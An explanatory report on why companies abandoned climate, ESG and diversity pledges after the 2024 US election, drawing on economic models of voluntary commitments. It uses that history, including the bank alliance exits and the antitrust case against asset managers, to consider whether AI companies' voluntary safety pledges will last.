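# Corporate retreat from climate, ESG and diversity pledges after the 2024 US election, and what it implies for AI safety pledges

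## What was pledged, and why the retreat is compared with AI

Around 2020 and 2021, hundreds of large companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions, to hire and promote more people from minority groups, or both. Most of these were voluntary pledges, meaning public promises by a company about its future conduct that no law required at the time. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 US presidential election, many of the same companies left the groups they had joined, softened their targets, and closed or renamed their programs. AI companies have made similar voluntary pledges about the safety of their most powerful models, so the climate and diversity retreat is an obvious place to look for a precedent.

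### ESG, DEI and net zero

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and refers to the use of these factors in investing and in running companies. Examples include a firm's carbon emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Pollman (2024), in *The Making and Meaning of ESG*, traced the term to a collaboration early this century between the United Nations and large financial firms. The people who coined it never settled whether the aim was better returns for shareholders, less harm to outsiders or some wider social good. That vagueness helped the term spread, because cautious pension funds and climate campaigners could both use it. It also made the term easy to attack, because critics could pick the meaning they disliked most.

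DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and refers to company programs on hiring, promotion, suppliers and workplace culture. The Advancing DEI Initiative's *The Law of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* explains that the term covers a range of quite different practices. A company can end one of them and keep the rest, so a firm reported to have "dropped DEI" may have done anything from cancelling a survey to ending every program.

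Net zero has a stricter meaning. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, from the UN's climate science panel, defines it as a balance between human-caused emissions and human-caused removals over a specified period. Carbon accounting divides a company's emissions into Scope 1 (what the company itself burns), Scope 2 (the energy it buys) and Scope 3 (the rest of its supply chain and its customers). Nearly all the emissions that matter in a bank's net-zero pledge come from the companies it lends to, so the pledge is mostly about emissions from other companies' operations, such as power stations and steel mills.

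### Who asked for the pledges

Investors pressed companies on climate early. Larry Fink runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which holds shares in thousands of companies for its clients. In *A Fundamental Reshaping of Finance*, Fink (2020) told chief executives that "climate risk is investment risk" and that BlackRock would be increasingly ready to vote against directors whose companies made too little progress. The threat had some weight because BlackRock had opposed or withheld votes from 4,800 directors at 2,700 companies the previous year, for all reasons together. Fink's demands were fairly modest. He wanted companies to disclose their climate risks and their plans for a world that kept warming below two degrees, but he did not ask them to promise net zero. He also mentioned workforce diversity as something investors should be able to see.

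On diversity, the pressure came more from customers and employees, and it rose suddenly after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. About 60% of Americans, and 80% of Black consumers, told the public relations firm Edelman that they would buy from or boycott a brand based on its response, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that June. These were stated intentions, collected within weeks of the killing, and may overstate what people would actually do, but companies acted on them. Many large firms had by then spent years presenting themselves as leaders in society, and their staff and customers expected them to take a stand, according to the NPR reporting in Michigan Public's *How corporate America got DEI wrong*. Sekou Bermiss, a professor of strategy at the University of North Carolina, argued there that many companies rushed into promises without working out the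 costs.

Estimates of how much companies promised vary widely. The Washington Post counted almost $50 billion from the country's largest companies in the year after Floyd's death. The consulting firm McKinsey counted $66 billion from the Fortune 1000 by the end of 2020 and about $200 billion by May 2021. The fourfold gap over roughly the same year probably arose partly from which companies each counted and partly from how loosely the companies had worded their pledges.

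Governments encouraged these pledges. In April 2021 Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy, US climate envoy John Kerry and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella body for financial firms. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) launched the same day with 43 banks holding $28.5 trillion in assets, according to UNEP's *Mark Carney, UN Race to Zero campaign, COP26 Presidency launch Net Zero* (2021). By the Glasgow climate summit that November, nearly 500 financial firms with $130 trillion between them had signed up to the umbrella body's aims, according to UN News' *COP26*. In August 2021 a divided Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also approved a "comply or disclose" rule on board diversity for companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Approves New Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*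 (2021) also notes that Goldman Sachs wanted at least two diverse directors on the board of any company it helped take public.

A pledge's constituency is a group, such as shareholders, customers or employees, that wants the pledge kept and can penalize the company for dropping it. This includes shareholders who vote out directors over a dropped target, but not poll respondents who disapprove and keep buying from the company. Governments fit this definition awkwardly because they can change sides. Federal officials applauded the pledges in 2021, but the administration that took office in 2025 opposed them, in the case of diversity through Executive Order 14173.

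### Forms of pledge and forms of retreat

The pledges took four forms, which differ in how easily an outsider can tell whether a company has kept its word.

The most visible kind of pledge is joining an alliance, where a company signs the same terms as its competitors. Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) agreed to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 and publish their progress every year. The alliance's target-setting guidelines applied on a "comply or explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave its reasons. The banks also signed "with the expectation that governments will follow through on their own commitments", so a bank that later wanted to leave could point out that governments had not done so.

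A numerical target sets a figure and a date, such as a percentage cut by 2030 in the emissions of the power companies a bank finances. It is the easiest kind of pledge to check and therefore the most embarrassing to miss. An internal program commits money and staff. Walmart, for example, put $100 million into a center on racial equity. The last kind, a published statement, costs the least. Walmart's chief executive declared in June 2020 that the company wanted to address racism in society "head-on", and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that pledge.

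One promise can take several of these forms at once. Banks that joined the NZBA had 18 months to set their first 2030 targets, and a bank could later resign from the alliance and keep every target. Whether that counts as a retreat depends on whether one looks at its membership or its targets.

Retreat also comes in four forms:

- Leaving is ending the pledge outright, by resigning from an alliance, cancelling a target or closing a program. Six of the largest US banks left the NZBA in December 2024 and early January 2025, and five Canadian banks followed later in January, as Frost, in *Top American banks exit net zero alliance*, reported for Euronews.
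- Weakening is keeping the pledge and asking less of it. In 2022, when Republican state attorneys general claimed that the NZBA broke competition law and some big banks came close to quitting, the alliance clarified that none of its recommendations were compulsory. The banks stayed.
- Renaming is carrying on with the work under another label. Joelle Emerson, who runs the diversity consultancy Paradigm, expected some companies that announced the end of DEI programs to do this.
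- Going silent is ceasing to talk about the matter, whatever happens to the work itself. Many companies took the letters "DEI" off their websites and out of their public statements.

Press coverage is most reliable for departures, because alliances publish lists of their members and a missing name is news. Silence is much harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has quietly kept a program or closed it. Some retreats could also fit more than one category. In June 2023, Fink announced that he would no longer use the term ESG, which he said both the far left and the far right had "weaponized". That could be renaming or the start of silence, depending on what BlackRock did next.

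### The AI safety pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and trust. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

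Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody revoked the commitments. Nobody had set up a way to monitor them either. Wang and colleagues searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that the 16 companies had done what they promised. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but didn't publish the evidence, and there are decent reasons not to publish security measures.

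The promises that 16 organizations made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Seoul terms also say that a signatory's approach "may evolve", provided the company makes the change public and gives its reasons. A company can therefore weaken its policy a great deal and still comply with the letter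 of what it signed.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, most focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists many revisions to that policy since, and in the February 2026 rewrite Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

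The AI pledges correspond only loosely to the climate and diversity ones. The White House and Seoul commitments resemble an alliance in that rivals signed common terms, but companies have no membership to resign. A framework is an internal program with a public statement attached. Numerical targets are scarce, and the closest equivalents are thresholds that each company sets for itself. An AI company that wanted to retreat would therefore have little to withdraw from. It would retreat mainly by rewriting its own document or by not following it, and outsiders might struggle to notice the latter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them. The paper also notes that new legislation increasingly builds the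 frameworks into reporting requirements, which would make some of these commitments less voluntary.

### Choosing a comparison class

A comparison class, which forecasters more often call a "reference class", is a set of similar past cases used to predict how a new one will turn out. To predict whether a planned bridge will run over budget, someone can study the plans or check how often earlier bridges did. The second method is often better, but it requires choosing which bridges to count, and that choice can determine the answer in advance.

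The forecast for voluntary pledges under political pressure depends on which cases are counted. It is grim if based on the six large US banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) within a few weeks of one another. The whole alliance in early 2025, when 135 institutions remained, including every major European bank, gives a much better forecast, at least until the alliance closed that October. Evidence from a single company can also point both ways. JPMorgan Chase was among the banks that left, but at about the same time its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was defending DEI as "good for business" and "morally right". Many companies had begun backing away from their diversity promises before the election, so grouping cases as "retreats after Trump's victory" already assumes part of the explanation.

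People who argue about AI pledges tend to compare them with a wider class of pledges without saying so. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* called policies like Anthropic's "voluntary and unenforceable" and warned that the profit motive would weaken them. A reader who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries replied in the comments that breaking one usually has consequences. The company looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own employees. It may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. The reader added that in many industries such promises were the first step towards law. Neither side counted cases, but most of the consequences the reader listed follow only if somebody imposes them, so it again matters whether a pledge has a constituency.

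The two questions are what drove the climate and diversity retreats and whether to expect AI safety pledges to go the same way. A common answer to the second assumes that AI safety pledges lack the shareholder and customer support that the earlier ones had. If that is right, the outlook is worse for AI, since even pledges backed by BlackRock's votes and Edelman's 60% were dropped. The assumption never quite fit Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which have had public shareholders all along. It also implies that investors and customers really were prepared to penalize companies for dropping a climate or diversity pledge, and that needs testing as much as the claim about AI.

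## Four explanations for dropping a pledge, and what each predicts

A company that drops a voluntary pledge has usually either lost its reason for making it or found a stronger reason to break it. Economists and political scientists had worked out several such reasons well before 2020, mostly by thinking about pollution. Their theories differ in what they predict about which companies will retreat, when they will do it and what will happen afterwards.

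### Why companies promise more than the law requires

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), distinguished three motives for good corporate conduct. It may be profitable in the long run, in which case the company mostly needs managers who look beyond the next quarter. The company may be acting for investors, customers and employees who will give up some money for a cause, which they call delegated philanthropy. Or its executives may be spending shareholders' money on causes of their own. Only delegated philanthropy needs supporters who will make that sacrifice, so a pledge that rests on the chief executive's convictions can survive without them, at least while that executive stays in the job.

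Companies also make promises because somebody threatens them. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, modelled an activist who wants a company to change how it makes things, and traced the activist's influence to the possibility that the public will join in. "Private politics" means that the campaign targets the company directly, without relying on lawmakers or courts. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, gives the example of Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage facility. Shell's gasoline sales in Germany fell by 20 to 30% at the height of the boycott, and the company gave in. An article in *Nature* soon concluded that the environmental damage would probably have been minimal, so customers can evidently influence a company even when they are wrong about the harm. But gasoline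 was an unusually good target, because drivers can easily use another station. Companies that sell machine tools to other businesses are much less vulnerable, and Baron suspected that most boycotts fail.

Companies may also make a pledge to prevent a law. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), consumers must bear the cost of organizing and lobbying, and companies can deter them by regulating themselves first. Suppose a pollution law would be worth $10 million to consumers and organizing to get it would cost them $6 million, so they would organize. If the industry voluntarily delivers half the benefit, the law would add only another $5 million. Organizing is then no longer worthwhile, and the industry avoids the law. This motive disappears when the threat of a law recedes, even if nobody has turned against the pledge itself.

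Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, accept that some programs began this way, but point out that forestalling law can't explain why environmental groups, which are often hostile to companies, set up voluntary programs of their own in forestry and fishing. In their account, outsiders can't see how clean a company is and may not believe what it says about itself, since it can go back on its word. A voluntary program works like a club whose members meet a common standard and in return share a reputation that non-members can't use. The club is more believable than a lone company partly because its rules are harder to change. By that reasoning, frontier safety frameworks, which each AI developer writes and rewrites for itself, should earn less trust than a common standard would.

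A club can still fail in several ways. Members may enjoy the reputation while ignoring the standard, which is why Potoski and Prakash stress outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. The standard may require nothing of them. Or members may keep their promises and find that nobody rewards them, which is the missing constituency problem again.

### A simple model

Earlier theorists had proposed four benefits that might repay a company for exceeding the law, and van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in their own *Green Clubs*, list them together: cheaper finance from green investors, higher prices from green consumers, harder work from motivated employees, and less regulation. Setting these against the costs gives a rough formula for the value of keeping a pledge:

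V = S + C + E + R − K − pL − D

S, C and E stand for the support of shareholders, customers and employees. Each measures how much the company would lose from that group's reaction if it dropped the pledge, so customers who dislike the pledge count as a negative. R is the value of heading off regulation, and K is the cost of doing what the pledge requires. Keeping the pledge carries a probability p of a legal or political penalty that would cost the company L, so the expected loss is p times L. D is the business the company loses to rivals without the pledge. The company keeps the pledge as long as V is above zero.

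Take a bank in a climate alliance, with purely illustrative figures. Its support and the value of forestalling regulation come to 30, compliance costs 10, a penalty would cost 200, and it loses no business to rivals. While the probability of a penalty is 0.02, the pledge is worth keeping:

V = 30 − 10 − (0.02 × 200) − 0 = 16

If hostile officials take office and the probability rises to 0.20, it isn't:

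V = 30 − 10 − (0.20 × 200) − 0 = −20

Nothing has changed among the bank's shareholders, customers or staff, and its climate work costs the same as before. The tipping point is a probability of 0.10. Even if the work were free, V would still be −10, so the bank would drop the pledge.

Now take an AI developer that has promised to hold back models it can't make safe. The figures are again illustrative. Support and the value of forestalling regulation come to 20, compliance costs 5 and the expected penalty is 4. As long as its rivals make the same promise, D is zero:

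V = 20 − 5 − 4 − 0 = 11

If they don't, and the developer loses 25 in business to them, the pledge goes:

V = 20 − 5 − 4 − 25 = −14

Both companies drop the pledge, and the headlines might look similar, but they would return under different conditions. The bank would return if courts threw out the cases against alliances like its own. Removing all of the AI developer's legal risk would only raise V from −14 to −10, which is still negative. The developer would return if its rivals made the same promise or a law obliged them to. A pause commitment is the AI pledge most exposed to this problem, because a developer that keeps it stops while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is the obvious case to check.

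The value of keeping a pledge, V, can be higher than the value of making one. The oil company BP, for example, had presented itself as the green company in its industry. Baron reports that a Greenpeace campaigner said in 2001 that this branding had given Greenpeace the impetus to hold BP to its "implicit promises", and that in 2002 BP withdrew from a lobbying group that wanted to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. A company may therefore keep an old pledge for years even if it would never make the same one today.

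The formula leaves out executives' own convictions, and it treats the choice as keep or drop when companies can also weaken a pledge, rename it or stop talking about it. A company will tend to choose the kind of retreat that removes its most pressing problem. If that problem is legal exposure, it can leave the alliance or rename the program while continuing the work and keeping some of its support. If the problem is the cost of the work, or lost business, it has a strong reason to cut the work and keep the name. So a company that drops the label but keeps the program probably has a legal or political problem, and one that keeps the label but cuts the program probably has a financial one.

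### How one exit can cause others

The six US banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance may not have decided independently, because each departure changes the remaining members' reasons for staying.

It may raise their exposure. Suppose an alliance has 12 identical banks with the same figures as the one above, and hostile officials can pursue one randomly selected member a year. Each bank's probability of a penalty is one in 12, about 0.083, and V is about 3. If two banks leave for unrelated reasons, the probability for the other ten rises to 0.10 and V falls to zero. If one more leaves, V falls to about −2 for the remaining nine, and all of them want to leave. This assumes that the attackers have limited capacity, which is fair for activist groups (Baron notes that they have to choose their issues) and probably for state attorneys general. It applies less well to a lawsuit against the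 whole alliance, where the number of members has little effect on each one's chance of being sued.

Departures also make membership less valuable. Potoski and Prakash compare a club to a language, which is more worth learning the more people speak it. Each new member helps to advertise the club, and each exit undoes some of that. Fixed costs matter too. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that each member's share of the club's costs falls at first as the club grows, so a shrinking club can become more expensive for those who stay. The effect has a limit, because a club that everyone has joined distinguishes nobody, as Potoski and Prakash had noted in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. The first few departures from a nearly universal alliance might even make the remaining members look better, but the departure of several of the country's biggest banks probably doesn't.

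Leaving also becomes less risky as more companies leave. In 2001 campaigners launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil, which sells gasoline in Europe as Esso, because, they said, it stood out from other oil companies in refusing to accept that burning oil causes global warming. The first bank to quit a climate alliance risks the same treatment, but a bank that leaves after nine others no longer stands out.

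The last way exits spread is through competition, which doesn't depend on legal exposure and matters most for AI. AI companies have no alliance membership to resign, so one that drops a promise doesn't leave the others more exposed, but it can still take business from them. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* sets out conditions under which firms do better if they all commit, but none gains by committing alone. Two AI developers with the figures above meet these conditions. If both promise, each has a V of 11, and if one drops the promise, the other's V falls to −14 and it drops the promise too. Whether either wants to drop first depends on how much business it would take from its rival by doing so. If that is more than 11, it gains by dropping even while the rival keeps its promise, and the arrangement was never stable.

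R can also fall for everyone. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, voluntary programs were most effective at dissuading voters, activists and officials from seeking strict laws when every company in the industry had joined.

Cascades make it hard to work out why companies drop their pledges. A bank that leaves late may face no particular threat and have loyal customers, and may be leaving only because others did. The first companies to leave are therefore better evidence of the causes.

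### What each explanation predicts

Mark Roe, a law professor, has recently argued for the legal and political explanation. His *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026) concerns the pressure that BlackRock and other large institutional shareholders put on companies. In ECGI's *Interview with Mark Roe on How Politics Shapes Corporate Governance and CSR*, he starts from the claim that activists turned to companies because government had failed to act. Without political support, the resulting corporate efforts were unstable and open to backlash. On this account pledges flourish when a law looks unlikely, whereas they should flourish when one looks likely if companies make them to forestall regulation. Both accounts predict a retreat after the 2024 election, but only Roe's requires someone to attack the pledges. If the threat of regulation merely faded, companies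 with no legal exposure should have lost interest in their pledges too.

Lost support means that shareholders, customers or employees stopped caring about the pledge, or were no longer willing to act on their concern. Cost includes both compliance and business lost to rivals, so it covers the AI developer in the example. The last explanation, emptiness, is that the pledge never changed what the company did. In the model, an empty pledge has a K close to zero, so it is cheap to keep as well as easy to drop. Emptiness alone therefore can't explain when a company retreats. Something else has to trigger the retreat, though a small legal risk or a mild complaint from a customer might be enough.

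| Explanation | What changes in the model | What should be visible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and political threat | pL rises | The most exposed companies retreat first and furthest. Many drop the label and keep the work. | Companies with little exposure retreat just as much |
| Lost support | S, C or E falls | Investor votes, customer pressure or staff pressure weaken before companies retreat | Support holds up until after the retreat |
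| Cost | K or D rises, or was always high | Expensive promises go first, even where there is no threat. Companies then stop doing the expensive thing. | Cheap promises go as quickly as expensive ones |
| Emptiness | K was near zero all along | Conduct doesn't change when the company drops the pledge, and hadn't changed when it made it | Conduct gets worse once the pledge is gone |

The cost and emptiness explanations are nearly opposites, because a pledge can't have been too expensive to keep if the company never acted on it. Evidence of what the company did should therefore count for one and against the other, while most other evidence is less helpful.

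Timing, for instance, does little to distinguish the explanations. A wave of retreats just after November 2024 fits a new legal threat, a fading prospect of regulation, and customers or investors who took the election as a sign that the mood had changed. It also fits companies dropping empty pledges that had become a nuisance. Retreats before the election are more informative, because the new administration's actions can't have caused them. Even then, though, state officials were already making threats, and companies could read opinion polls. Clustered exits don't help much either, since a cascade, in which one exit prompts the next, looks the same from outside as a shock that hits every company at once.

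Unchanged conduct after a company drops a pledge is the easiest result to misread, because it has two likely explanations. The pledge may have been empty, or the company may still be doing the work but have stopped talking about it for fear of a lawsuit. The company's conduct when it first made the pledge can help distinguish the two. If its conduct improved then and stayed improved after it dropped the pledge, the pledge had an effect and only the public label had become risky. If its conduct changed at neither point, the pledge was probably empty.

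Companies' own explanations also deserve some suspicion. For example, a bank that leaves an alliance because it fears a state attorney general has good reason not to say so.

Comparing companies that faced different threats at the same time is more promising, such as US and European banks, or federal contractors and companies that sell nothing to the government. These comparisons are still imperfect, because the groups differ in other ways. European banks were less exposed to Republican attorneys general, but they also had different customers, regulators and shareholders, so a gap between them and US banks could be due to different levels of support for the pledges as easily as to fear of the attorneys general.

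Two causes can also be jointly responsible. The earlier bank with a V of 16 stays if only its support falls by 10, which leaves V at 6, or if only the probability of a penalty rises to 0.06, which leaves V at 8. If both happen, V is −2 and the bank leaves, and its exit could fairly be attributed to either the investors or the attorneys general.

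## Climate pledges: the order of events from 2024 to 2026

### Pressure before the election

Republican officials were attacking corporate climate pledges at least three years before the 2024 election. In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which barred state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. The state later blacklisted BlackRock over its ESG practices (Bernd, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, 2026).

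The NZBA nearly lost its big US members in 2022, partly in a dispute over its own rules. JPMorgan, Bank of America and others objected to stricter enforcement of the targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The banks stayed, but that December Vanguard, the second-largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), the equivalent group for investment managers.

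The threats became more specific in 2023, when the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing whether JPMorgan and other banks were boycotting the oil and gas industry by belonging to the NZBA, a finding that would have barred them from state contracts (Knight, *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance*, 2025). The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee also investigated investors' climate groups and in June 2024 accused them of running a "climate cartel".

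None of the six largest US banks left the NZBA during this period. Paxton's reviews threatened only their business with one state, which was probably worth less to them than the trouble of a public exit. The threat from state officials therefore can't explain the later departures on its own. Something else must have changed in late 2024.

### The banks leave

Trump won the election on November 5, 2024. On November 27, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, alleging that they had used climate groups to suppress coal production. Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on December 6. Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America followed before the end of the year, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan left in early January. All six left before Trump took office on January 20, so they can't have been reacting to anything his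 administration had done. They may have been reacting to the states' lawsuit or to what they expected the administration to do.

The banks said little about their reasons. JPMorgan gave none, and told reporters that it was focused on "pragmatic solutions" for low-carbon technology and energy security. Citi told GTR that it would concentrate on the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, the NZBA's umbrella body. Paxton called the departures a "major step in the right direction", and his office closed its reviews of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, according to Knight. Whatever their motives, the four banks gained a legal benefit within weeks of leaving.

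Canada's six largest banks had left the alliance by the end of January (ESG Dive, 2025), and several of Japan's largest left in March. In April the remaining members loosened the alliance's guidelines, which in version 3 no longer required banks to aim strictly at limiting warming to 1.5°C. Lucie Pinson, director of the campaign group Reclaim Finance, complained that mandatory requirements had become mere guidance, and called the change "a giant leap backward" in NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance*.

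A similar concession had kept the banks in the alliance in 2022, but the April changes failed to do so. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and the Swiss bank UBS left in early August. Looser rules make a pledge easier to keep, but they do little for a bank whose problem is being listed as a member. The departures are therefore modest evidence that the burden of the rules wasn't the main reason for leaving.

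Barclays was unusually clear that other banks' exits had led to its own. Jezebel's *Big Banks Don’t See Upside in Climate Promises Anymore* quotes it as saying that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". This may have been a convenient excuse, or the alliance may have lost its value to Barclays as members left.

On August 27 the steering group of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance paused the alliance's activities and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether. In the same statement, the alliance urged banks to "remain steadfast in implementing their net-zero commitments" (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). Members voted on October 3 to cease operations immediately. The alliance's guidance survived, and version 4 refers to banks in general instead of the alliance and its signatories. Banks can still follow it but don't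 have to disclose whether they do.

### The asset managers and the antitrust case

BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) on January 9, 2025, and explained its exit more candidly than the banks had. It told clients that its membership had caused confusion about its practices and had drawn legal inquiries from public officials. NZAM suspended its activities a few days later. When it eventually reopened, it had a new commitment statement and no longer asked members to support net zero by 2050.

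The lawsuit against the three asset managers rests on antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. The economic idea behind it is simple. Suppose ten identical producers each sell 10 million tons of coal a year at $50 a ton, and mining costs $40 a ton, so each makes $100 million. Suppose also that the price rises by $0.50 for every million tons withdrawn from the market. If one producer cuts its output to 9 million tons, it makes less money than before:

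9 million × ($50.50 − $40) = $94.5 million

If all ten do the same, the price rises to $55 and they all make more:

9 million × ($55 − $40) = $135 million

No producer wants to cut alone, but an investor with shares in all ten would like them all to cut. The states' argument, as summarized in the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, goes like this:

1. The three firms acquired large shareholdings in coal companies that compete with one another.
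2. They joined climate initiatives such as NZAM and Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses heavy emitters to cut emissions. Members publicly committed to using their shareholdings for that purpose, which the states call substantial evidence of an agreement between competing investors.
3. They then put pressure on the coal companies, for example by voting against directors whose companies disclosed too little about climate risk.
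4. Coal output fell and prices rose in certain markets between 2019 and 2022.

The first and third steps support a claim under the Clayton Act, which restricts buying or using shares in ways that lessen competition but exempts passive investors. The second supports a claim under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The states don't need to show that the investors wanted higher coal prices. They say concern about the climate is no excuse for "an illegal deal". A separate claim accuses BlackRock of misleading customers by pursuing climate goals with funds it had sold as purely financial.

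BlackRock replied that coal production had fallen because power stations had been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. That explanation is a serious problem for the fourth step. The period also included the pandemic and the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the effect of a few shareholder votes will be hard to isolate. The third step has a weakness too, since asking a company to disclose its climate risks is different from telling it to mine less. At a hearing in June 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle wondered whether pressure for disclosure was enough to sustain the case.

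The NZBA said in its defense that its recommendations weren't compulsory and that each bank set its own targets. JPMorgan still takes this position, writing in its *Sustainability Report 2024* that it sets targets using its "own independent assessment" and that they are not meant to restrict its financing. Those two statements address the charges of collusion and of boycotting oil companies, respectively, so lawyers may well have helped write them.

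In August 2025 Judge Kernodle let most of the case go ahead. The ruling doesn't indicate who will win, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would be plausible if the allegations were true. But he accepted as evidence of an agreement that the firms had joined a climate initiative at around the same time, had made parallel public commitments and had a "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". That reasoning is a problem for alliances, because the common terms and public promises that make their pledges more believable than a single company's also give a plaintiff evidence of the agreement it needs to show.

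In May 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, filed a statement of interest that Law360 described as support for the states. This was the clearest way the change of administration raised the legal risk of belonging to an alliance. The filing came well after the North American banks had left, but before HSBC, Barclays and UBS did.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, a small sum for a firm of its size, and denied acting unlawfully. The other terms will matter more. For five years Vanguard will not urge any company in its US funds to take particular steps to reduce emissions, and it will not threaten to sell shares to change a company's behavior. It also agreed to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, and to stay out of any organization that requires climate commitments from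 its members. Vanguard had left NZAM three years earlier, so leaving an alliance evidently doesn't remove the risk of a lawsuit over what a company did as a member.

BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the suit, which State Street called "baseless and without merit" in Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). In March 2026 the two firms asked Kernodle to throw out the claims based on electricity bills, and in May they argued that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and retail electricity prices. BlackRock has repaired its relations with Texas Republicans. The state took it off the blacklist in 2025, and in May 2026 Larry Fink appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train electricians.

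Those relations may soon matter less. In November 2026 Texans elected a new governor and attorney general who have promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. If Texas loses interest in the suit, the other states could carry on without it. Even if the legal threat weakens, it won't be possible to test whether the banks left the NZBA because of it by seeing whether they rejoin, because the NZBA no longer exists.

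### Leaving an alliance and dropping a target

Five of the six US banks that left the NZBA still had their own climate targets in March 2025. Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 targets for financed emissions (those of the companies it lends to) at the end of February, along with its goal of bringing them to net zero by 2050. It said that many of the conditions its clients needed for the transition had not come about.

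The table gives the latest position of each of the six, along with two Canadian banks that changed their targets in 2026.

| Bank | Left the NZBA | Targets for financed emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | December 2024 | 2030 targets still in place in March 2025 |
| Wells Fargo | December 2024 | Dropped its 2030 targets and 2050 goal in February 2025 |
| Citi | December 2024 | Reaffirmed its 2050 goal in 2026 |
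| Bank of America | December 2024 | Keeps its 2030 targets and its goal of net zero before 2050 |
| Morgan Stanley | January 2025 | 2030 targets still in place in March 2025 |
| JPMorgan | January 2025 | Keeps 2030 targets for individual sectors |
| Royal Bank of Canada | January 2025 | Dropped its 2030 targets in 2026 but keeps its 2050 goal |
| Scotiabank | January 2025 | Dropped its 2030 targets and 2050 goal in 2026 |

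Bank of America gives its position in its *Climate related Financial Disclosures For Financial Year Ended 2025*, and Citi gives its position in a statement quoted in Truthdig's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surges as Big Banks Retreat From Climate Pledges* (2026).

In October 2025, JPMorgan abandoned its promise to cut emissions from its own buildings and electricity use by 40% by 2030, but in the same report it kept its 2030 targets for lending to sectors such as aviation, steel and cement. JPMorganChase's *Carbon Compass*, its account of how it sets and measures targets, still lists the lending targets. By the end of 2024, the bank had cut its own emissions by 14% from a 2017 baseline, according to Trellis' *Why JPMorgan dropped its ‘time-bound’ 2030 emissions reduction goal*. Steady progress would have required about 22% by then. The bank cited rising power demand and the economics of the available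 options.

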